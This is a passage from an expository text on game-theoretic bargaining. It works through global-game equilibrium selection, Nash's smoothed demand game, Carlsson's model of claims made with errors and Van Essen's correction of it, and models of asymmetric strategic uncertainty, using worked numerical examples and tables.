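The elimination argument starts from values of θ that neither party may ever expect to see. If θ is above 0.3, Ann would rather go to court than settle for 0.3, so she claims 0.7 whatever Leo does. Suppose Leo's estimate is exactly 0.3. He thinks there is an even chance that Ann's estimate is higher than his, and if it is, she is sure to claim 0.7. A high claim would therefore earn him at most half of 0.7 less half of 0.3, which is 0.2, so he claims 0.3. If Ann's estimate is a little under 0.3, she now thinks Leo is at least as likely as not to claim 0.3. Her high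 claim is then worth about half of 0.7 plus half of 0.3, or 0.5, against a sure 0.3 from a low claim. Repeating this reasoning extends the range where Ann claims high and Leo claims low downwards from 0.3. The opposite pattern extends upwards from −0.3, and the two ranges meet at 0. Once the errors are small enough, Ann gets the large share whenever θ is positive and Leo gets it whenever θ is negative.

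No value of θ makes 0.3 Leo's best claim regardless of what Ann does, because he would always want 0.7 if she claimed 0.3. The version of the theorem that requires dominant actions for both players therefore doesn't cover this game, but Hoffmann and Sabarwal's version does, because it requires them for only one player.

The players often fail to coordinate when θ is close to 0. Suppose their errors are independent and uniformly distributed between −s and s. At her cutoff, Ann is indifferent between a sure 0.3 and a gamble that pays 0.7 if Leo claims low and about 0 if he doesn't, so she must believe that he claims low with probability 3/7. If the two cutoffs were equal, she would put that probability at 1/2 and strictly prefer the high claim. Ann's cutoff therefore lies a little below 0 and Leo's a little above. The difference between two such errors exceeds 0.148s with probability 3/7, so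 the cutoffs are 0.148s apart and, by symmetry, lie at −0.074s and 0.074s. When θ is exactly 0, each player claims high with probability 1.074/2, or about 0.537. Both claim high with probability 0.537², or about 29 per cent. Another 21 per cent of the time, both claim low and waste 0.4 of the surplus.

Better lawyers would not reduce the 29 per cent, since s cancels out of the calculation. As Morris and Shin point out for the investment game, the two players' choices are independent once the state is given. At θ = 0, Ann's error, which is independent of Leo's, may put her on either side of her cutoff. Smaller errors bring the cutoffs closer to 0 in the same proportion, so the players are just as likely to end up on the wrong sides of them.

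As the errors get smaller, breakdown is possible over a narrower range of θ. With errors of at most 0.01, it is possible only when θ lies within about 0.011 of 0. If θ is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1, the overall chance of breakdown is about 0.2 per cent.

The risk at the boundary depends on the claims and, slightly, on the distribution of the errors. With normally distributed errors it is 30 per cent instead of 29. It falls to 17 per cent if the two divisions are 0.6/0.4 and its mirror image, and rises to 58 per cent if they are 0.9/0.1 and its mirror image, because a player who has only 0.1 to fall back on will accept poor odds.

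The method can also give one side a surprisingly large advantage. Suppose a breakdown leaves Leo with 0 and Ann with a fallback of θ, which is never negative and occasionally exceeds 0.3. The Nash products are now 0.21 − 0.3θ for 0.7/0.3 and 0.21 − 0.7θ for 0.3/0.7. The division that gives Ann 0.7 is risk dominant for every positive θ, so with small enough errors she gets 0.7 even when her fallback is worth 0.01 and both of them know it is worth about that. The possibility of a fallback above 0.3, however rare, is enough to select this division. If the modeller gave the same uncertain fallback to Leo instead, he would get 0.7.

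If Ann's fallback can also be negative, she loses her advantage when it is, but Leo doesn't gain a firm one. His own breakdown payoff is always 0, so no state forces him to claim high, and both divisions remain possible when θ is negative. Hoffmann and Sabarwal give an example with the same feature, in which two countries each choose between attacking and backing down. Country 2's gain from attacking an opponent who backs down is known, while country 1's is slightly uncertain and always positive. Their theorem predicts that country 2 backs down whenever country 1 has more to gain than country 2, but it makes no prediction when country 1 has less to gain.

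### Doubts about the size of the surplus

An employer and a union who each estimate next year's profit are unsure how much there is to divide. The claims are again 0.7 and 0.3, both players get 0 if bargaining breaks down, and the surplus S is at least 1.0 but less than 1.4. Each player observes S with a small error.

A high claim of 0.7 and a low claim of 0.3 add up to 1, which is never more than S, while two high claims add up to 1.4, which is always more. The payoffs from each pair of claims are therefore the same for every value of S, so a signal about S doesn't help the players choose. If Ann always claims 0.7 and Leo always claims 0.3, neither can gain by changing their claim at any signal, so this is an equilibrium. It is also an equilibrium if they swap claims, or if both randomise in the right proportions. Elimination removes none of these equilibria, because each claim is a best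 reply to one of the other player's claims.

Widening the range of S to include values above 1.4 would not let elimination spread to lower values of S. Above 1.4, 0.7 is the dominant claim for both players. Just below 1.4, however, two claims of 0.7 no longer fit, so a player who expects the other to keep claiming 0.7 should claim 0.3.

The equilibrium in which Ann takes the large share survives almost unchanged when the errors are again independent and uniform between −s and s, and all values of S near 1.4 are equally likely. Ann always claims 0.7. Leo claims 0.3 until his signal reaches 1.4 − s/7, where he thinks there is a 3/7 chance that S is large enough for two high claims, and he claims 0.7 above that. Ann's chance of a clash is highest, at about 16 per cent, when her signal is slightly below 1.4. Her expected payoff is therefore always at least 0.58, compared with 0.3 if she claimed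 0.3. The equilibrium with the roles reversed also survives, and both do so however small s becomes.

Uncertainty about the surplus S does not select between the divisions 0.7/0.3 and 0.3/0.7, partly because they have the same Nash product at every S. Neither is risk dominant, and a larger surplus helps Ann and Leo equally. Breaking this tie is not enough. With the mediator's drafts, 0.7/0.3 and 0.4/0.6, the second division is risk dominant at every S from 1.0 to 1.3, and above 1.3 both players make their high claims. But Ann can still claim 0.7 throughout, with Leo claiming 0.3 until his signal reaches 1.3. Her risk of a clash is then at most 1/8, so she expects at least 0.61, compared with 0.4 from her low claim. Selecting the risk-dominant division requires states in which the players have no alternative to it, and uncertainty about S creates none. The court's order did create them, because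 a large θ strengthens one party and weakens the other.

Reversing the order of one player's claims gives Ann and Leo's game its complementarities, but it doesn't work for a crowd of identical players who all do worse when more of them make the same choice. *Notes on Strategic Substitutes and Complements in Global Games* (Morris and Shin, 2005) analyses such a crowd, in which each player has a private payoff from one action and the other action's payoff falls as more people choose it. Elimination leaves a single strategy only if this crowding effect is below a limit, and the limit falls as the private payoffs move closer together. With almost no prior information about the average payoff, the limit is about 0.18 when the private payoffs have a standard deviation of 0.1, and about 0.018 when it is 0.01. *Global Games with Strategic Substitutes* (Harrison and Jara-Moroni, 2021) proves that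 vanishing noise does select one equilibrium in a class of such games with two actions if the players' payoffs differ, so that they switch actions at different signals.

### A third claim

Real negotiators usually have more than two divisions to choose from. We return to the case where both players get 0 if bargaining breaks down, and now also allow Ann and Leo to claim 0.5. Ann's payoffs are as follows.

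| | Leo claims 0.3 | Leo claims 0.5 | Leo claims 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann claims 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Ann claims 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Ann claims 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |

If Ann claims 0.7 instead of 0.5, she gains 0.2 when Leo claims 0.3, loses 0.5 when he claims 0.5, and gains nothing when he claims 0.7. Her gain falls and then rises as Leo claims more, so the game has no strategic complementarities under the usual order of claims or its reverse. No other order works either. Ann's gains from claiming 0.7 over 0.5 move in one direction only if Leo's 0.7 is placed between his 0.3 and 0.5. But her gains from claiming 0.5 over 0.3 are 0.2, 0.2 and −0.3 when Leo claims 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and these move in one direction only if his 0.7 is placed at one end.

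*Strategic complementarity in games* (2024), a survey, describes games with complementarities as ones where a player's best response increases in the rivals' actions. Ann's best replies to claims of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 are 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, so they fit this description once Leo's claims are put in reverse order. The pattern can fail when she is unsure what he will claim. Suppose she thinks he is equally likely to claim 0.3 or 0.7. She claims 0.7, which is worth 0.35 on average, against 0.3 for claiming 0.3 and 0.25 for claiming 0.5. Now suppose Leo claims 0.5 whenever he would have claimed 0.7. Claiming 0.7 is still worth 0.35 to Ann, but a claim of 0.5 is now sure to succeed, so she switches to it. She claims less because Leo does, whereas with two possible claims, a lower claim by Leo could only lead her to claim more.

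The theorem of Frankel, Morris and Pauzner for games with many actions assumes strategic complements. Hoffmann and Sabarwal allow each player to have either strategic complements or strategic substitutes. This game has neither, so these results don't settle whether noise selects one equilibrium. With the court's order, noise does not select one, as a short calculation by hand shows.

Suppose all three claims are available and a breakdown again pays θ to Ann and −θ to Leo. If θ is above 0.5, eliminating claims step by step leaves only 0.7/0.3. Ann drops 0.3 because 0.7 always earns her more. Leo then drops 0.7 because it would always lead to a breakdown, and Ann no longer has a reason to claim 0.5. By symmetry, only 0.3/0.7 survives when θ is below −0.5. Elimination can therefore start from both high and low values of θ.

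In one equilibrium the players use all three claims. They split equally when θ is between −0.1 and 0.1, Ann gets 0.7 above that range, and Leo gets 0.7 below it. The boundaries are where the Nash products of neighbouring divisions are equal. At θ = 0.1, for example, (0.7 − θ)(0.3 + θ) = (0.5 − θ)(0.5 + θ). In another equilibrium nobody claims 0.5, and the players behave as they did when they had only two claims. If Ann expects Leo to claim 0.3 or 0.7, a claim of 0.5 succeeds only when he claims 0.3, and then 0.7 would have succeeded too, so she never wants to claim 0.5. Leo doesn't either if he expects her to claim only 0.3 or 0.7.

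| θ | Equilibrium with three claims in use | Equilibrium without the middle claim |
|---|---|---|
| below −0.1 | 0.3/0.7 | 0.3/0.7 |
| −0.1 to 0 | 0.5/0.5 | 0.3/0.7 |
| 0 to 0.1 | 0.5/0.5 | 0.7/0.3 |
| above 0.1 | 0.7/0.3 | 0.7/0.3 |

The table leaves out the narrow bands around each boundary where the errors can still cause a mismatch. Both equilibria exist however small the errors are, so the noise does not rule out the one without the middle claim. That equilibrium is clearly worse when θ is near 0, because it produces the 29 per cent chance of breakdown even though both players could have had 0.5 for certain.

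A unique prediction is also possible without complementarities. Morris and Shin's survey reports a sufficient condition, due to Atsushi Kajii and Stephen Morris, for an equilibrium to withstand any small doubt about payoffs. Each player has a minimum probability they must assign to the other's equilibrium action to stick to their own, whatever else the other might do. If the two players' minimums add up to no more than 1, the equilibrium meets the condition. In a game with two actions each, this is essentially risk dominance.

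With a breakdown worth 0 to both, the equal split beats both other divisions in pairwise comparisons, 0.25 to 0.21, but it fails this stricter condition. Ann needs to be 60 per cent sure that Leo will claim 0.5, because if he claims 0.7 she would have done better claiming 0.3. Leo needs to be equally sure that Ann will claim 0.5, so the two probabilities add up to 1.2. Against 0.7/0.3 alone, only Leo's claim of 0.5 is risky, and against 0.3/0.7 alone, only Ann's is. When all three divisions are possible, both claims are risky.

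The problem gets worse as the claims get closer together. If they are 0.01 apart, Leo might claim 0.51, and Ann could protect herself by claiming 0.49 instead of 0.5. She would give up only 0.01, so she will claim 0.5 only if she is at least 98 per cent sure that he will too.

### The full range of claims

There seems to be no published global-game analysis of the one-shot demand game in which players can claim any share. The three-claim example suggests that such an analysis would be unlikely to produce one answer, because the equilibrium that uses only 0.3 and 0.7 remains an equilibrium when other claims are available. If Leo claims either 0.3 or 0.7, any claim by Ann between those two succeeds only when 0.7 would, and any claim above 0.7 sends them to court. As long as the court never orders a payment larger than 0.7, she would rather claim 0.7.

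The same reasoning works for 0.6 and 0.4, or for 0.8 and 0.2. If the court's payment never exceeds half the surplus, then for any share above one half there is an equilibrium in which Ann gets that share when θ is clearly positive and Leo gets it when θ is clearly negative. When θ is 0.05, which makes Ann's position slightly stronger, she may get 0.6, 0.7 or 0.8, and small errors in the lawyers' estimates don't rule out any of these shares. Kamijo's result still holds in this game, and the division that risk-dominates every other in pairwise comparisons gives her 0.55. But global games select the risk-dominant division only when the players face just two divisions, and here the uncertainty about θ doesn't determine which two.

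Dominance regions are also hard to obtain. When the players can claim any share, Ann's best claim is whatever Leo's claim leaves, unless she prefers breakdown. So no single claim is best against every claim he might make unless her breakdown payoff is at least the whole surplus.

The closest published work avoids these difficulties by applying the global game to a later stage. In *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (Dutta, 2011), two players announce any demands they like. If the demands are incompatible, each player chooses between sticking to the demand and accepting what the other has offered. A player who backs down bears a cost, as a political leader does after breaking a public promise. The players don't know these costs when they make their demands, but each learns them with a small error before the second stage. The noise therefore affects a game in which each player has only two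 actions, where risk dominance can decide the outcome.

Suppose both players face the same cost of backing down. Ann has demanded 0.7 and Leo 0.6, so Ann has been offered 0.4 and Leo 0.3. As in the choice between the mediator's drafts, the player with the better offer has more to lose if both stick, so Ann backs down. She gets 0.4 less her cost, and Leo gets 0.6. If the cost is above 0.4, backing down is worse than getting nothing, so both stick. Otherwise, the player who demands less wins the clash, so each would like to demand slightly less than the other. Dutta shows that incompatible demands cannot be part of an equilibrium when the costs are equal.

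When the players' costs are independent, the result requires high costs to be at least as likely as they would be if costs were uniformly distributed between zero and the whole surplus. Under that condition, disagreement again disappears, and there is an equilibrium in which both players demand exactly half. Carlsson and van Damme's theorem does not apply directly to Dutta's model, because the second-stage game depends on the players' demands, and for any positive amount of noise some pairs of demands leave more than one outcome possible. Much of the proof shows that these pairs have a negligible effect on what the players demand.

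## Errors in the demands and the Nash bargaining solution

When Ann and Leo can claim any share, many divisions remain equilibria even if the players are slightly unsure of their payoffs. In his 1953 article, forty years before global games, Nash instead made the players unsure whether their claims were compatible. He changed the demand game so that claims adding up to slightly more than the surplus still had some chance of success, which he called smoothing the game, and asked which equilibria remain as the smoothing shrinks to nothing.

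### Nash's smoothed game

Let x be Ann's claim, y Leo's claim and p the probability of agreement. In the smoothed game, p is 1 if the claims add up to 1 or less, and falls quickly towards 0 as their sum rises above 1. Duman and Trockel use a function of this kind, which for a surplus of 1 is p = e^(−t²/k), where t is the amount by which the claims exceed the surplus and k sets the degree of smoothing. With k = 0.01, the players get what they claim 99 per cent of the time if t is 0.01, 37 per cent of the time if t is 0.1, and less than 2 per cent of the time if t is 0.2.

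Ann's expected payoff is xp. If she asks for a little more, she gains that amount whenever the players agree, but agreement becomes less likely, and she loses the whole of x when it fails. Her claim is best when these two effects balance, at p = rx, where r is the rate at which p falls as the claims rise. Leo's condition is p = ry. Both conditions have the same r because p depends only on the total of the two claims, which rises equally whichever player asks for more. Both can therefore hold only if x = y.

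Suppose Ann claims about 0.7 and Leo about 0.3, and that another 0.01 from either of them would lower the probability of agreement by two percentage points. Asking for 0.01 more would gain each of them about 0.01 if they still agreed, but the lower chance of agreement means that Ann would lose about 0.02 × 0.7 = 0.014 and Leo about 0.02 × 0.3 = 0.006. Ann therefore does better to ask for less and Leo to ask for more. With k = 0.01, neither wants to change their claim when each asks for about 0.505. These claims total 1.01, slightly more than there is, but both are met 99 per cent of the time. As k shrinks, both claims approach 0.5.

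Nash's argument also covers bargains in which the two players' gains don't add up to a fixed sum, such as the barter between Bill and Jack. Let u and v be the payoffs that the players claim, and d₁ and d₂ their disagreement payoffs. Ann maximises pu + (1 − p)d₁, and Leo does the same with v and d₂. The first-order conditions are

p + (u − d₁) ∂p/∂u = 0 and p + (v − d₂) ∂p/∂v = 0.

Under each condition, a player who tries to gain 1 per cent more makes agreement 1 per cent less likely. The pairs of claims with the same agreement probability as the equilibrium form a curve. At the equilibrium, a small move along this curve that raises Ann's gain by 1 per cent lowers Leo's by 1 per cent, so the product of their gains doesn't change to first order. If the curve bends outwards, as the edge of the feasible set does, the product is highest at this point. As the smoothing shrinks, the curve approaches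 the edge of the feasible set, and the point with the highest product approaches the Nash bargaining solution.

The smoothed game also explains why a cautious player gets less. If Ann's payoff is √x, increasing her claim by 1 per cent raises her payoff by only half a per cent, so she stops raising her claim sooner than Leo does. Her claim ends up half the size of his, and in the limit she gets 1/3, as the Nash formula predicts. Volij and Winter found that Nash's original model lacks a chance of failure. The smoothed game includes one, and Ann's own claim affects it.

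This argument relies heavily on p being smooth. Suppose instead that both players think the surplus is equally likely to be anywhere between 1 and 1.02. The probability of agreement then falls linearly from 1 when the claims total 1 to 0 when they total 1.02. If Ann claims 0.7 and Leo 0.3, either player claiming an extra 0.001 would lower that probability by five percentage points. The expected loss would be 0.035 for Ann or 0.015 for Leo, against a gain of at most 0.001, so neither changes their claim. Every division that gives each player more than 0.02 is still an equilibrium. The same holds as the range of possible surpluses narrows, with an ever smaller minimum share.

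With the smooth function, demanding slightly more than the surplus adds almost no risk of failure, so both players raise their demands until the added risk outweighs the gain. With the straight line, the risk rises fast enough from the start to keep them from exceeding the surplus. Eric van Damme's proof of Nash's conjecture, which Duman and Trockel set out, allows for such cases. It shows that only the Nash solution stays close to an equilibrium under every smoothing in a broad class, while other divisions survive some smoothings but not all. This result depends on treating the two players alike, since for any other division Duman and Trockel construct a lopsided class of smoothings that singles it out.

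### Why critics called the device artificial

In their 1957 textbook *Games and Decisions*, R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa accepted Nash's mathematics for the smoothed game but wrote that "we fail to see why it is relevant" (quoted by Duman and Trockel). Anbarci and Sun quote a harsher phrase of theirs, "completely artificial mathematical escape". Luce and Raiffa's objection is fair. If Ann and Leo know that the surplus is exactly 1, they also know that claims totalling 1.01 will fail, so it isn't obvious why they should care about the equilibria of a slightly different game.

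Anbarci and Sun also count the economist Thomas Schelling among the critics, because he wrote in 1960 that smoothing was "in no sense logically necessary". Schelling was less hostile than this suggests. In the same sentence he allowed that the idea could guide players who need to settle on one division and have no better way to choose. He saw the smoothed game as a clue, like a round number or a precedent, which helps only if each player expects the other to notice it. It might therefore help two players who had both read Nash, but players who had not would need some other clue.

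The smoothed game also needs a source of extra money when claims that exceed the surplus succeed. Anbarci, Rong and Roy, in *Random-Settlement Arbitration and the Generalized Nash Solution*, point out that either the players are unsure how much there is to divide or an outsider has to make up the difference. Martin Osborne and Ariel Rubinstein avoided this in 1990 with a version in which claims that exceed the surplus always fail, and claims that nearly exhaust it sometimes fail too. The players therefore sometimes lose a surplus that would have covered their claims, which Anbarci and colleagues find unnatural.

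### Claims that arrive with errors

A better defence would name a real cause that makes the probability of agreement fall gradually. Carlsson's *A bargaining model where parties make errors* (1991) proposes that people make mistakes when they carry out their claims. Both players know the surplus and the rules, so the earlier question of who pays for excessive claims doesn't arise.

In the version Van Essen describes, a buyer and a seller name prices for an object. Suppose Ann is selling something worth nothing to her and 1 to Leo. Her claim is her asking price, and his claim is 1 minus his bid. A random error then changes each price. If the bid is at least as high as the ask after these errors, they trade, and otherwise both get nothing. When the bid is higher than the ask, the leftover is the part of the surplus that neither player claimed. The price lies a fixed fraction λ of the way from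 the ask to the bid, so Ann gets her claim plus a fraction λ of the leftover, and Leo gets his claim plus the rest. This is the leftover rule, and both players know λ in advance.

Errors in the demands make the probability of agreement fall gradually as the players ask for more, which Nash had to assume. If the intended demands add up to exactly what is available, the actual demands are incompatible half the time. This happens less often the more the players intend to leave unclaimed, so they want to leave a margin, whereas in Nash's smoothed game they demand more than is available.

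Whether a deal goes through depends only on the sum of the two intended claims and the sum of the two errors. Ann and Leo therefore face the same probability of agreement, and raising either intended claim by 0.01 lowers it by the same amount. They differ only in what they gain by claiming more and what they lose if the deal fails.

### What the leftover rule decides

As the errors shrink, the equilibrium of this model approaches an asymmetric Nash bargaining solution, and the leftover rule determines which one. Anbarci and Sun describe the result this way. Common summaries, including Van Essen's description of Carlsson's claim, say less accurately that the limit is the Nash bargaining solution. A short derivation shows why the limit depends on the leftover rule.

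Let P be the agreement probability, and let f be the rate at which P falls as either player raises the intended claim. Assume that payoffs are proportional to money. If Ann raises her claim by a small amount δ, she gains δ in every deal that still goes through. But the leftover shrinks by δ, and she would have received a fraction λ of it anyway, so her net gain is only (1 − λ)δ. The increase also destroys some deals, with probability fδ. These are the borderline deals in which the claims would only just have fitted. They had no leftover, so Ann loses her own claim in them, whose average we can call A. Her intended claim is best when

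(1 − λ)P = fA.

Leo receives a fraction 1 − λ of the leftover, so his net gain from claiming δ more is λδ. If C is the average size of his claim in the borderline deals, his condition is

λP = fC.

In a borderline deal the two claims use up the whole surplus, so A + C = 1. Adding the two conditions gives P = f, which means A = 1 − λ and C = λ.

Ann's intended claim differs from the average A by at most the largest possible error, so as the errors shrink, her claim approaches 1 − λ, the fraction of the leftover that goes to Leo. With uniform or bell-curve errors, the condition P = f also brings the agreement probability close to 1, because f is very large unless the players leave enough room to make clashes rare.

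For example, suppose that Ann receives 70 per cent of any leftover. Near the equilibrium, claiming an extra 0.01 lowers the probability of agreement by about one percentage point. If the players were dividing the surplus equally, Ann would gain only 0.003 by claiming 0.01 more, since she would have received the other 0.007 from the leftover anyway, and she would lose 0.005 through the added risk of disagreement. Leo would gain 0.007 and also lose 0.005. Ann therefore asks for less and Leo asks for more until she has about 0.3 and he has about 0.7, where each player's expected loss from claiming 0.01 more equals the gain, 0.003 for Ann and 0.007 for Leo.

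Anbarci and colleagues call this result counter-intuitive, because the player whom the rule favours ends up with less. It makes sense if we think of the leftover as insurance. A player who will receive most of the unclaimed surplus loses little by claiming too little, and so has little reason to risk a larger claim. The opponent knows this and claims more. In the extreme case where Leo receives the whole leftover, the price is always Ann's ask, so Leo has no reason to bid less than the object is worth to him. Ann in effect makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer and asks for nearly that much.

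If the players don't value money in proportion to its amount, the same steps give the asymmetric Nash solution with a bargaining weight of 1 − λ for Ann. The ordinary Nash solution appears only when λ is 1/2. The shape of the errors doesn't affect the limit, and neither does a difference in size between Ann's errors and Leo's, since both players face the same total. (It is different when each player has separate doubts about the other's claim. In that case, Andersson and colleagues find, the less uncertain player gets the larger share.)

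The leftover rule did not affect the set of equilibrium divisions in the exact demand game. With errors, it can fully determine the outcome, even though the leftover shrinks to zero. The table gives the limit for several rules when payoffs are proportional to money.

| What happens to the leftover | Ann's share | Leo's share |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody gets it | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The players split it equally | 0.5 | 0.5 |
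| The players split it in proportion to their claims | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 70 per cent goes to Ann, 30 per cent to Leo | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 30 per cent goes to Ann, 70 per cent to Leo | 0.7 | 0.3 |

The first three rows are the rules that Connell and Rasmusen discuss. If nobody gets the leftover, each player keeps the full benefit of a higher claim, so the two conditions become P = fA and P = fC, and the claims must be equal. Under the proportional rule, each player's final share is their claim divided by the sum of the claims. Near an exact fit, claiming an extra 0.01 then raises Ann's final share by 0.01 times Leo's share. At 0.7/0.3, Ann would gain 0.003 and Leo would gain 0.007, even though Ann has more to lose from a breakdown, so the players settle only at the equal split.

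Predicting the outcome therefore requires knowing the rule as well as that the errors are small. An outsider who saw Ann and Leo trading through a platform but didn't know how it sets the price between an ask and a bid could not say whether Ann would get 0.3 or 0.7. If Ann and Leo could choose the rule beforehand, each would want the leftover to go to the other, so part of the bargaining problem would become a dispute about the rule.

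An arbiter who favors Ann can help her, but a leftover rule that favors her hurts her. Anbarci and colleagues study a demand game in which incompatible claims usually end the talks, but sometimes an arbiter imposes one of the two claims. The wider the gap between the claims, the less likely this is. Both players believe that the arbiter will choose Ann's claim with probability q and Leo's with probability 1 − q. As the chance of arbitration shrinks, the outcome approaches the asymmetric Nash solution with a weight of q for Ann. If payoffs are proportional to money, she gets the fraction q of the surplus. The arbiter may impose her claim, which rewards her for claiming more, whereas the leftover rule rewards her for claiming less.

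Their model also offers a plausible origin for Nash's smoothing, because incompatible claims have a chance of succeeding without anyone supplying extra money. They cite the 2011 strike at the airline Qantas, which the Australian government unexpectedly sent to arbitration. But the result still requires that the chance of arbitration fall in a suitable way as the claims become more incompatible, and that both parties know how it falls.

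### Bounded errors and Van Essen's correction

Van Essen argues that Carlsson's own proofs are unreliable because they mishandle errors of limited size. If no error can exceed 0.05, for example, an ask of 0.3 and a bid of 0.7 always lead to a trade, an ask of 0.7 and a bid of 0.3 never do, and prices closer together sometimes do. The formula for a player's expected payoff differs in each case, but Carlsson uses one formula throughout and differentiates it as if the limits of integration did not depend on the players' choices. Van Essen concludes that readers should treat all of Carlsson's results with scepticism, including the result about the limit.

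Part of this criticism seems too strong. A single formula can cover every case if the density of the errors is set to zero outside their range, and Van Essen concedes that the notation is not wrong. The derivative is a more serious problem. The expression Van Essen quotes contains the slope of the error density. For uniform errors that slope is zero inside the range, so the expression would wrongly imply that a seller's payoff never changes with her price. The expression works only for densities that fall continuously to zero at both ends.

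The derivation of the 1 − λ share doesn't depend on these formulas. It uses only the rate at which the agreement probability falls. That rate also exists for uniform errors, because the sum of two independent uniform errors has a continuous density. The derivation assumes that an equilibrium with trade exists and shows where any such equilibrium must lie once the errors are small. It doesn't show that there is only one.

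Van Essen proves both for a simpler model. An intermediary reports the buyer's bid and the seller's ask, each with an independent error that is equally likely to be anywhere between −z and z. If the reported bid is at least as high as the reported ask, the buyer gets the object. The buyer pays the reported bid, the seller receives the reported ask, and the intermediary keeps the difference. Since neither player gets any of the leftover, the limit should be an equal split by the argument above.

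The proof derives each side's best price for every price the other might name. If the buyer bids more than z, the seller's best ask lies between z and the bid. When the bid rises by 0.01, the best ask also rises, but by less than 0.01. The buyer's best bid responds to the ask in the same way. Because each player responds to a change by the other with a smaller change, the two best-response curves can cross only once, and that crossing is the only equilibrium in which trade can happen.

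For an object worth 1 to the buyer, the equilibrium ask s and bid b add up to 1 and satisfy

b − s = 2z(s − z)/(s + z).

With errors of at most 0.05, the seller asks for about 0.46 and the buyer bids about 0.54. Trade breaks down only if the errors together close the 0.08 gap between these prices. The errors can close a gap of at most 0.1, and they cause a breakdown about 2 per cent of the time.

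| Largest possible error | Seller's ask | Buyer's bid | Chance of trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.437 | 0.563 | 93.1% |
| 0.05 | 0.460 | 0.540 | 98.1% |
| 0.01 | 0.490 | 0.510 | 99.9% |

Neither side gains by moving away from these prices. With errors of at most 0.05, the seller expects about 0.450. If she raised her ask by 0.01, she would earn more per trade but trade less often, and would expect only 0.447. If she lowered it by 0.01, she would expect 0.448. The same holds for the buyer, and the intermediary keeps the remaining 8 per cent of the surplus on the average deal. As the errors shrink, the bid stays between 1/2 and 1/2 + z, so both prices approach 1/2 and each side gets half.

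Equilibria without trade also exist, however small the errors are. If the seller asks for at least 1.05 and the buyer bids −0.05 or less, errors of up to 0.05 can't make them trade. Neither gains by changing their own price, because they would lose on any trade this made possible. These equilibria correspond to the one in the original game where both players claim everything. But they require the seller to ask for more than the object is worth and the buyer to bid a negative price. If prices had to be between 0 and 1, the equilibrium with trade would be the only one, because each side's best reply to any such price is unique and lies in that range.

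When the errors are so large that z is at least half the value of the object, the seller asks for exactly z, the lowest price at which she can never make a loss, and the buyer bids 1 − z for the same reason. Neither responds to small changes in the other's price. The prediction is still unique, but it comes from the players' caution about the intermediary and has little to do with bargaining.

This model is less open to the charge of artificiality than Nash's smoothing. Ordinary software errors, such as rounding a price or misreading an entry, can make a pair of claims fail even when the parties know exactly what they are dividing. But the model assumes that both sides know how the errors are distributed and have no chance to notice a misreported price and try again. It also assumes that they can work out the best margin and care about the small gains from doing so.

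These gains can be very small. Suppose the errors are at most 0.05 and the parties have settled into prices centred on 0.70, with an ask of 0.66 and a bid of 0.74. This isn't an equilibrium, because each would do better by naming a lower price. But the seller gains only about 0.001 of the surplus by moving to her best ask, and the buyer gains about 0.002 by moving to his best bid. If the errors are at most 0.01, with an ask of 0.6904 and a bid of 0.7096, neither gains more than about 0.0001. In general, the gains shrink roughly with the square of the errors. When the errors are tiny, the theorem still selects the equal split, but two parties who are used to a 70/30 division and ignore differences of one part in a thousand have no reason to leave it.

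## When the two sides face different uncertainty

In Nash's smoothed game, and in Carlsson's model of claims that arrive with errors, Ann and Leo always agree on how likely a deal is. Real negotiators often don't know each other equally well. A union may have studied an employer for twenty years, while the employer has just hired a head of personnel who has never met the union's leaders. Andersson and colleagues model such cases by giving each player a private belief about the other's claim, and the shares depend on how the two beliefs differ.

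### Doubts about the other's claim

Ann knows the surplus, the rules and her own claim x, but she is unsure of Leo's claim y. She treats it as y plus t times a random draw, so a smaller t means less doubt. If the draw comes from a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and t is 0.01, she thinks there is about a two-thirds chance that Leo's claim lies within 0.01 of y. Leo has a similar belief about Ann's claim, possibly with a different distribution. In equilibrium, each player makes the best claim given their own belief. Andersson and colleagues call a division robust to strategic uncertainty if the equilibrium claims approach it as t shrinks to zero for at least one pair of beliefs, and strictly robust if they do so for every pair.

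A belief may be lopsided. For example, Ann may think that Leo tends to claim more than y. But the belief must be log-concave, which means that the logarithm of its density bends downwards, as it does for the bell curve. The probability of a surprise therefore has to fall at least exponentially with its size.

The players make no errors in this model, and Leo claims exactly y. When the doubts are small, the two claims add up to less than 1, so the players always reach a deal and lose only the part of the surplus that neither claimed. Neither player can know that a deal is certain, so each guards against disagreement.

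### The tail-ratio formula

Let m be the margin that the players leave unclaimed, so that m = 1 − x − y. Ann expects a deal unless Leo's claim exceeds y by more than m. Let F₁(m) be the probability she gives to a deal and f₁(m) the density of her belief at that point, and let F₂ and f₂ be the same for Leo. If Ann raises her claim by a small amount δ, she gains δ with probability F₁(m) and loses x with probability δf₁(m). Her claim is best when F₁(m) = x f₁(m), and Leo's is best when F₂(m) = y f₂(m). Dividing one condition by the other gives

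x / y = [f₂(m) / F₂(m)] / [f₁(m) / F₁(m)].

The ratio f/F is the proportional rate at which a player's chance of a deal falls as they ask for more. If Ann's chance falls three times as fast as Leo's, she claims a third as much as he does.

As the doubts shrink, the margin shrinks too, but more slowly. Suppose it stayed at one standard deviation of a bell curve. Ann would then have a 16 per cent chance of losing a claim that may be worth half the surplus. She could remove most of that risk by lowering her claim by one more standard deviation, which is very little when t is tiny. The players therefore leave a margin that covers more and more standard deviations. In the limit, the ratio of the shares equals the ratio of the two rates far out in the tails of the players' beliefs, where the other side claims much more than expected.

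If the two beliefs are identical, the rates are equal at every margin and the players make equal claims. If both beliefs are bell curves with a standard deviation of 0.01, each player claims 0.488 and sees a 0.7 per cent chance of breakdown. As the uncertainty shrinks to zero, each player's share approaches half.

### Unequal spreads

Andersson and colleagues also consider bell curves in which the standard deviation of Ann's belief about Leo is three times that of Leo's belief about her. As the uncertainty shrinks to zero, Leo, who is less uncertain, gets the whole surplus. Solving the two conditions for particular levels of uncertainty shows how the claims approach this division.

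| Leo's standard deviation | Ann's standard deviation | Ann's claim | Leo's claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.32 | 0.59 |
| 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.88 |
| 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.01 | 0.98 |

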